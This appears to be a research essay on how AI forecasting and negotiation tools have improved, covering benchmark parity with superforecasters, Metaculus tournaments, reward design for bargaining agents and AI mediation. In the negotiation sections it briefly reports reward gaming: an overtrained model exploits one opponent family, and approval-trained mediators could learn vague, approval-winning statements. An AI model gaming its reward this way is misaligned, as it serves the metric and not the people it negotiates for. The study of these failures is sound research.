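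It is less clear that such training produced today's best forecasting systems. In mid-2025, Paleka and colleagues wrote that the strongest systems had mostly used existing models without special training in forecasting. That may be changing. Torchcast, whose three submissions led an early ranking in July 2026, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, but its description doesn't separate what each contributes.

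### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with long records of exceptional accuracy. According to Hindustan Times, research from 2015 found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The gap between AI models and superforecasters has narrowed at a fairly steady rate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

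Parity seems to have come slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test of whether Cassi's system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to rule out equal accuracy.

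The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions follow templates and ask, for example, whether a published economic figure will rise. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is sound. The AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for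 the autumn of 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasts on market questions with the market's price, which is itself a good forecast and is visible to both people and models when they forecast. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with advantages over the market of 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points, though the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 resolved questions.

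The benchmark's own test models depend heavily on the market price. On an index from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. This shows that a model can get a respectable score on market questions with almost no independent skill. It doesn't show that the best systems are copying, because the test models were plain models without the research tools that Cassi uses.

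### Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the other main comparison. In its seasonal tournaments, a team of 10 professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions as a team of the 10 best bots. The Pros' forecasts are hidden from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers mean the Pros did better.

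| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equal teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time by chance. With the same spread of results, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions for a lead of 0.26 to reach two standard errors, so the teams are practically level. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, which now looks reasonable or a little late.

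Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, according to Metaculus, and in the summer four did. Combining the ten best bots raises their accuracy, but adding weaker ones lowers it, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. In this open contest, hundreds of entrants spend about four months forecasting questions such as the price of Brent crude or whether any American state would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth places. The result is impressive but less informative than the matches with the Pros, because the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Entrants also earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer, which favours a machine that can update every forecast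 every day.

Some of the systems have made money as well. FutureSearch, the company behind the fifth-placed entry, gained about 6% in roughly three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. That ranking is a reason for caution, because the top few of a very large number of traders will include some who were lucky. Even a skilled trader needs some luck to multiply a stake more than 50,000 times.

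### How well the predictions fit

The record fits spillover best. Jeffrey Liang, the developer who won the cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Metaculus reports that hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in its spring tournament. A person with little money can compete at this level because most of the skill comes from general models that anyone can rent.

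The spillover doesn't seem to have come from better reasoning alone. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots did not gain on the Pros, even though OpenAI's reasoning models improved enormously at contest programming over roughly the same period. If practice on programs and mathematics had directly improved forecasting, the bots should have gained ground then. They improved between mid-2025 and early 2026, as agents became able to do long research tasks.

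Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, gives a plausible reason why forecasting tools should improve. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. AI laboratories have trained these research skills intensively for coding and office work.

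The bots may have improved more than the flat period suggests. The margins of error were wide, and the Pros had AI tools too, so they may also have been improving. ForecastBench shows steady gains over much of the same time.

The design of the tool around the model also matters, and increasingly so. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give different general models the same prompt and a summary of the news. One of these bots came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, when most rivals could pay to use the same models. After an earlier tournament, Metaculus had concluded that design choices make a larger difference once everyone uses frontier models.

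The better systems split the work into steps. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, has another model analyse their reasoning, and then settles on a probability. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a current probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both as new evidence comes in.

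All this seems to add the equivalent of several months of progress in the underlying models, though the amount is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate of nine months, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also from Astral Codex Ten, puts the lead of specialised systems at about six months.

Verification explains the order in which skills arrived better than it explains the overall pace. AI reached parity on dataset questions, which resolve on schedule and have long histories, about two months before it did on market questions. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions by 3.47 points and lost on yes-or-no questions by 2.51, though the numerical result comes from only 21 questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* attributes AI's strength on dataset questions to established databases as well as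 quick feedback, so public data also explains the order.

AI systems have now caught up with professional forecasters on short questions. A strict version of the verification explanation fits this less well, because outcomes are slow and noisy enough that forecasting should have lagged far behind coding. AI systems could catch up without much practice on outcomes because many of the skills involved, such as finding documents and calculating from them, are easy to check.

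Demand seems to have influenced forecasting tools only at a late stage. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's co-founder as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they can move fast when they expect to make money. Another start-up, Mantic, has customers who use its forecasts in trading and has worked for the British government. Those sales followed the improvement in general models more than they caused it, and investment in the start-ups is tiny compared with what laboratories spend on coding.

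Demand may matter more from now on. Google DeepMind and xAI have entered ForecastBench, and a small edge in accuracy can be worth a lot to a trading firm. The firm also has a strong reason to keep its best system private, so public rankings could eventually understate how accurate the best systems are.

Forecasting gives little support to the idea that AI tools improve because their developers use them. If developers' own use were important, AI should be unusually good at predicting progress in AI, which they think about constantly. But Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress year after year. Earlier in 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. However, the errors are strongly correlated, so they may amount to one large mistake rather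 than many separate ones.

### Long-range and unprecedented questions

The results so far come from questions that resolve within months and mostly have plenty of precedents, but governments often need to know what will happen decades ahead, what a policy would change, or how likely an unprecedented event is.

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens first, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and still placed the best superforecasters ahead.

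Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. For example, if the Democrats win because the economy is bad and it then stays bad, a forecast could correctly link their victory to a weak economy they didn't cause. An AI system can try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a machine.

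Causal forecasts are hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what follows. This would show how much less accurate a system's causal forecasts are than its ordinary ones, if the gap in the game is similar to the gap in the real world.

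Forecasts of distant events take the longest to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the institute could score them on 38 near-term questions. Superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well, but this doesn't show how either group would do over thirty years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but according to Hindustan Times nobody has had time to test this rigorously. One alternative to waiting would be to train a model only on older text and have it forecast recent decades, though it would have far less to learn from.

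Forecasts of rare events are hard to judge even when the horizon is short. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, and one adviser says 2% while another says 1%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care a great deal about the difference. By the formula for n, it takes more than 3,000 independent cases to tell which adviser is more accurate.

This kind of skill barely affects a benchmark's average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the 50% questions scores 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of rare events but is moderately good on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, which is better. A developer who trains or selects a model on the average score will therefore favour skill on questions with near-even odds.

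Companies are already selling answers to the harder questions. Metaculus's Autocast tool will forecast anything a user types in. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking it about the chance of a war between the United States and China, and whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. For questions like the second, Autocast has no track record that a user could check before relying on the answer.

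## When negotiation tools should improve, and how they have

Negotiations seldom end in the kind of undisputed answer that settles a forecast. Checking is easy only in a simplified negotiation.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have to settle a delivery date and a payment date. Getting its preferred delivery date is worth 6 points to A and 2 to B. Getting its preferred payment date is worth 2 to A and 6 to B. If they split the difference on both, A gets 3 + 1 = 4 points, and so does B. If A chooses the delivery date and B the payment date, each gets 6. Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling. A program that has the four numbers can score any deal instantly.

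In a real dispute, nobody has all four numbers. Each company hides its values, because B could charge heavily for early delivery if it learned how badly A wanted it. A may dispute what B says payment is worth, and A's own view of delivery may change when a customer cancels an order. The deal is worth 6 points to A only if B keeps to it, and A may not find out for years whether B has.

### Which parts a machine can check

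Negotiation combines several skills, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Part of the work | What a machine can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and analysis | Whether figures, precedents and past contract terms are right | Whether a guess about the other side's priorities is right |
| Drafting | Whether the text includes every agreed term and contradicts none | Whether the wording will hold up in a later dispute |
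| Bargaining over price | The price against each side's limit, if the limits are known | The effect on future dealings between the two sides |
| Mediation | Whether the parties accept a proposal | Whether a better one existed and whether they will keep to it |
| Treaty talks among many parties | Points in an invented game | What governments really want and whether they will comply |

If easy verification drives progress, preparation, drafting and price bargaining should improve first, mediation later and treaty talks last.

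If the public-data explanation is right, negotiation tools should improve slowly in almost every setting, because companies and diplomats keep their talks private. Online haggling is an exception. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million price negotiations on eBay. Elsewhere, developers have to make their own records. According to the Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit*, researchers who built an AI negotiation coach called ACE first had to collect transcripts of students bargaining.

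Demand for negotiation tools comes mainly from procurement and online commerce. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using Pactum's software in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually. Software companies, including Salesforce and Intercom, now study AI negotiation too. This demand should favour agents that bargain for one side, since a company will pay for an agent that lowers its bills. A good mediator benefits all the parties, so each has less reason to pay for one.

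AI labs' own use should do little to improve negotiation tools. Their staff seldom negotiate, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes automated negotiation tools as peripheral to core AI progress. Spillover could still help, as it did in forecasting. If it does, bargaining should improve with each new general model, without special training.

### Two kinds of training signal

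Developers can get a training signal by inventing what each player values. They give each player a private list of point values, let the players negotiate, and have a program score the result. In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself or earlier versions, so it never runs out of opponents.

Self-play works very well in chess, where beating a strong copy requires strong moves. In negotiation, two copies can do well by settling into a shared habit, such as always meeting halfway after two offers, that fails against a person who doesn't share it. Scored games also fix the issues in advance, whereas real negotiators often reach a deal by adding an issue nobody had mentioned. The games usually leave out reputation too, so lying in one game has no consequences in the next.

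The alternative is to ask the parties what they think of the result. Real people then supply the values, and nobody has to write them down. But the parties can't rate a deal they never considered. In the two-issue example, both companies might call the 4–4 split fair without learning that 6–6 was available. Ratings also leave out people who are affected by the deal but weren't in the room, and they are collected before anyone knows whether the deal will last.

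Researchers tried scored games first. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained models in 2017 to divide bundles of items by chatting, in a game called Deal or No Deal. In 2022, Meta's CICERO reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. It combined a language model with a planning module that proposed joint moves. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, so CICERO's success is stronger evidence that AI can negotiate within a known game than that it can handle disputes where the parties disagree over what counts as winning.

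### Bargaining over price

A price negotiation has a natural score, the share of the available saving that a buyer captures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on this reward:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the most the buyer can pay, C is the least the seller can accept and P is the agreed price. If B is $50, C is $30 and P is $35, the buyer gets $15 of the $20 between B and C, for a score of 0.75. Walking away scores 0, and offering more than B scores −1. The buyer practised on 802 real products against an untrained copy of the same model, while a program blocked any offer from the seller below C.

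At first, the buyer opened close to its limit. It soon learned to open low, then went so low that sellers walked away and the share of completed deals fell to its lowest point. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while arguing for longer and still closing about 90% of deals. For one product with a limit of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid $56, while the trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

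On 128 products it hadn't seen, the trained buyer scored 0.77. GPT-5.4, then a current OpenAI model, scored 0.40 with extended reasoning and 0.35 without. A small group had produced a much better bargainer than the general models on sale, as QUEEN's developers did in chess. Both cases suggest that the laboratories had put little effort into a skill they could have trained.

The score overstates the buyer's advantage in real markets because the buyer was tested against the same kind of seller it had practised against. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41, still more than double GPT-5.4's 0.18 as a buyer. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Most of the deals the trained buyer missed must have been possible, since other buyers closed them without exceeding their limits. The reward counts only the buyer's share, so the seller's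 loss when a deal fails doesn't affect training.

Bergemann and colleagues found that a model could negotiate firmly without closing fewer deals. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, with binding offers sent separately from chat so that a program could read them. The most successful model started far from its limit and then made measured concessions, which got it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. The most accommodating model got the smallest share and the fewest deals when it was the buyer.

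Training smaller models was harder. Imitating examples of good bargaining roughly doubled the share of the gains they captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but lost some of the extra share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

General models are good at reaching agreement but slow to do so. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared AI agents in supply-chain talks with a theoretically ideal bargainer. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible value, but they took about 3 rounds while the ideal bargainer took 1.25. With the cost of delay included, the agents kept 66.2% of the value, compared with 96.4% for the ideal bargainer.

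Models may also be too agreeable to bargain well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, studied sellers who had to divide a limited number of messages among several buyers. General models tended to focus on the highest early bid and didn't look for buyers with larger budgets. They attribute this to training on human preferences, which rewards politeness and cooperation. If so, training models to be pleasant assistants also makes them worse at bargaining, and general progress could improve bargaining less than it improved forecasting.

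Most of these results compare models with each other, but *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also included people, who settled halfway between the two sides' limits, at about $230,000. Deals involving some of the AI models settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, and several AI sellers revealed that minimum early. The models were small, and OpenAI has since replaced them.

### Deals with several issues

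With a second issue, the players can increase the deal's total value as well as compete for shares of it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models find trades like the one between A and B. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, bargained over ten terms of a car deal, including price, warranty and delivery. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities.

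In their private reasoning, the agents noted these priorities early and accurately, but they then gave the other side what it wanted without asking for much in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Giving both sides the list raised the sum of their scores only from 1.096 to 1.148. The final terms depended more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what each side valued. Requiring the agents to write down a concession and a demand before each offer didn't help either.

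Analysis is therefore ahead of bargaining, as the verification explanation predicts, although the agents received the priorities in plain words instead of having to uncover them.

Researchers can train models directly on the missing step with a scored game. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 to negotiate as the seller on contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The reward was the seller's own points, with a penalty for failing to agree. They tested each seller on the same 1,152 negotiations against two buyers it had not been trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

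Training raised the score of the largest model, with 31 billion parameters, by 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. It didn't detectably help the smallest, with 2.3 billion, until the researchers tripled the size of each training adjustment. With the larger adjustments, a model with 12 billion parameters improved as a seller from 0.525 to 0.601. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.504, no better than the 12-billion-parameter model before training. These comparisons are exploratory, and the models ran with different settings, but they suggest that the large recent advances in coding have done little for bargaining.

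At the original adjustment size, the larger models gained mostly at the buyer's expense. The buyer's loss equalled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion model and 93% for the 31-billion one, and the two sides' combined score hardly changed. With the larger adjustments, these shares fell to 55% and 48%, and the combined score rose by about 0.04. The sellers had found some trades that helped both sides, even though they were rewarded only for their own points.

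The reward could favour such trades directly, since the program scoring a game has both sides' points. In the two-issue example, A's score is highest, at 8, when A wins both issues and B gets nothing. Multiplying the two sides' scores gives 0 for that outcome, 16 for the even split and 36 for the trade. This would mean changing one line of code. But a company buying a sales agent has little reason to prefer one trained this way, even though society would benefit from better deals.

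Overtraining can also produce a bad negotiator. One small model, trained with adjustments ten times the original size, improved mainly against the buyer from the same family as its training opponents. More than half its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% of them included stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. Tests against a single opponent would have hidden much of this.

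### Agents that bargain for people

It isn't obvious how much an AI agent's instructions matter. In a study run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the results depended on the instructions. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. Judges scored each agent on the value it won, the total value of the deal, the impression it left and the number of turns it took.

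Agents with warm instructions reached more deals, and in negotiations with several issues they won more points overall. But when a deal was reached, warm agents won fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. This fits Bergemann and colleagues' finding if warmth shows mainly in an agent's tone and firmness in the numbers it offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that many theories of negotiation recommend being both very warm and very dominant, which people can rarely keep up but an AI agent can.

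The competition also tested whether AI ratings can replace human ones. The impressions agents formed of each other correlated at 0.54 with the impressions of human negotiators, so they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the human ratings.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

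Anthropic also ran three other markets with the same people. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus users each completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35.

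The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If Anthropic had trained agents on these ratings, Haiku's worse deals would have earned about the same reward as Opus's better ones. A gap of two or three dollars may be too small to annoy anyone, and people might judge a deal on a salary or a house more carefully, but in those deals they seldom see what a better negotiator would have won.

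Instructions mattered less here than in the competition. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Model quality made a clear difference, so there was some spillover from general ability, but the small sellers' results against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra show that the spillover is limited.

Markets can also go wrong in ways that can't be seen in any single bargain. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open simulation with invented customers and companies, where AI agents search for goods, question businesses, negotiate and pay. Tabacof and Joglekar cite its finding that AI buyers favour the first proposal they receive. If real buyers' agents did the same, sellers would compete to answer fastest rather than to offer the best terms.

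### Mediation

A mediator helps other people agree and has no stake in the price, so developers have mostly trained AI mediators on people's approval. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

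The process takes five steps, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) sets out:

1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The system drafts several statements of the group's common ground.
3. The members vote for the one they prefer.
4. They write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements and the group votes again.

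One model writes the drafts and another predicts how strongly each person will endorse them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that the system took dissenting views into account as well as the majority's. The system gained this modest advantage by training on human approval, without any objective test of a good agreement.

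Critics doubt that approval is the right target. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreement and emotion help people understand each other's values, and that optimising statements for agreement removes both. The objection matters for training as well as for democracy, because a vague statement can win broad approval without settling anything, and a system trained long enough on approval would probably learn to produce such statements.

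Approval may also not be sensitive enough to train on. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities with or without an AI facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without a facilitator and with each of two kinds, while ratings for feeling heard were 4.5 without one and 4.4 with each kind. Either the facilitators made little difference or the ratings failed to capture the difference they made, and in both cases a developer would learn almost nothing from the ratings.

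Tasks with a right answer would give a clearer signal. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people chose between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice, and the evidence for that choice had to come out in discussion. A facilitator that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out this evidence. In half of those groups, two or three members learned all the facts in the correct candidate's favour. A developer could automatically reward a facilitator for bringing out such evidence while still training it on real conversations. However, these tasks involve sharing information, not resolving conflicting interests.

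Simulated disputants are cheaper than real groups, but then a machine has to judge the results. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had a model rate the degree of consensus on a five-step scale from very low to very high, which introduces the biases of any AI judge. *Habermolt* (2026) replaces the participants with AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf, because having to read and reply limits how much people can take part. This could speed up practice enormously, provided the representatives accurately reflect the preferences of the people they represent.

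### Talks among many parties

Negotiation teachers have long used scored games to let students practise treaty talks, and researchers now test AI on the same kind of game. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models of GPT-4's generation showed meaningful skill at one such game without special training. But an attempt to reproduce that work found that the results depended on the model and the software around it, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

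Such games greatly simplify negotiation. In one from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the parties must agree on five issues with four options each, and each party has a private point value for every option. There are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals, so a computer can list them all and find the best ones in a moment. In real treaty talks, governments also negotiate over which issues to include, leave some wording vague on purpose so that everyone can sign, and may fail to win approval at home.

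Diplomats use AI mostly to prepare for negotiations. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a tool from ComplexChaos that simplifies information around climate talks. The article also describes plans to extend this work to other fields with staff from bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It is weak evidence that the tool improves agreements, because it praises the tool by quoting OpenAI, whose models the tool uses. But it fits the prediction that analysis would come before bargaining.

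### Whether money could change the order

Forethought and 80,000 Hours want these tools sooner than the market would supply them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that AI could make complicated talks more manageable by processing large amounts of information, and could act as a trusted intermediary for secrets that people won't share directly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests building interfaces in advance, so that people can use each new ability at once, and persuading those who allocate computing power to favour important tools. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* extends the idea to governments, which could use a joint project to develop helpful abilities before dangerous ones. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* favours speeding up such tools but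 warns that the field is immature and uncertain.

Training environments look like the easiest thing to buy. Tabacof and Joglekar's longer runs used 128 negotiations a step for 104 steps, or 13,312 in all, with AI models as the buyers. At $50 for half an hour of an expert's time, the rate assumed earlier for checking, human buyers would have cost about $670,000. A large laboratory could afford that, and its model could no longer succeed by exploiting the habits of one AI opponent. The human buyers would still be pursuing invented goals unless they had something real to win or lose.

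Better data would take longer to get. *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends curating datasets for important uses, with alignment research as its example. For negotiation, the most useful records would link the conversation to what happened afterwards, such as whether a supplier delivered on time. Large buyers have such records for thousands of contracts, but sharing them would reveal their bargaining methods.

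A trusted intermediary could solve part of the problem by collecting each side's private values, so that a program could find the 6–6 trade and score it. But the parties would then have a reason to lie. Suppose the intermediary chooses the split with the largest product of the two reported gains, as the mathematician John Nash proposed. If A claims to value delivery at 3 and payment at 5, instead of 6 and 2, the rule gives it all of the delivery issue and a fifth of the payment issue. A's true gain rises to 6.4, B's falls to 4.8, and the total falls from 12 to 11.2. Bergemann and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in sales. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private, no voluntary system can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

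A buyer, such as a government, would supply the missing demand by promising to pay for a mediation tool once it passed a stated test. The buyer would first have to write the test, and so would face the verification problem. It could pay for agreements that still held after two years. If 70% of agreements last with ordinary mediation and 80% with a better tool, a trial would need about 300 disputes in each group to detect the difference reliably. A court that handles thousands of small claims could run that trial, and the results would help train the next version of the tool. The same test would not work for major treaties, because governments sign too few of them and each differs too much from the last.
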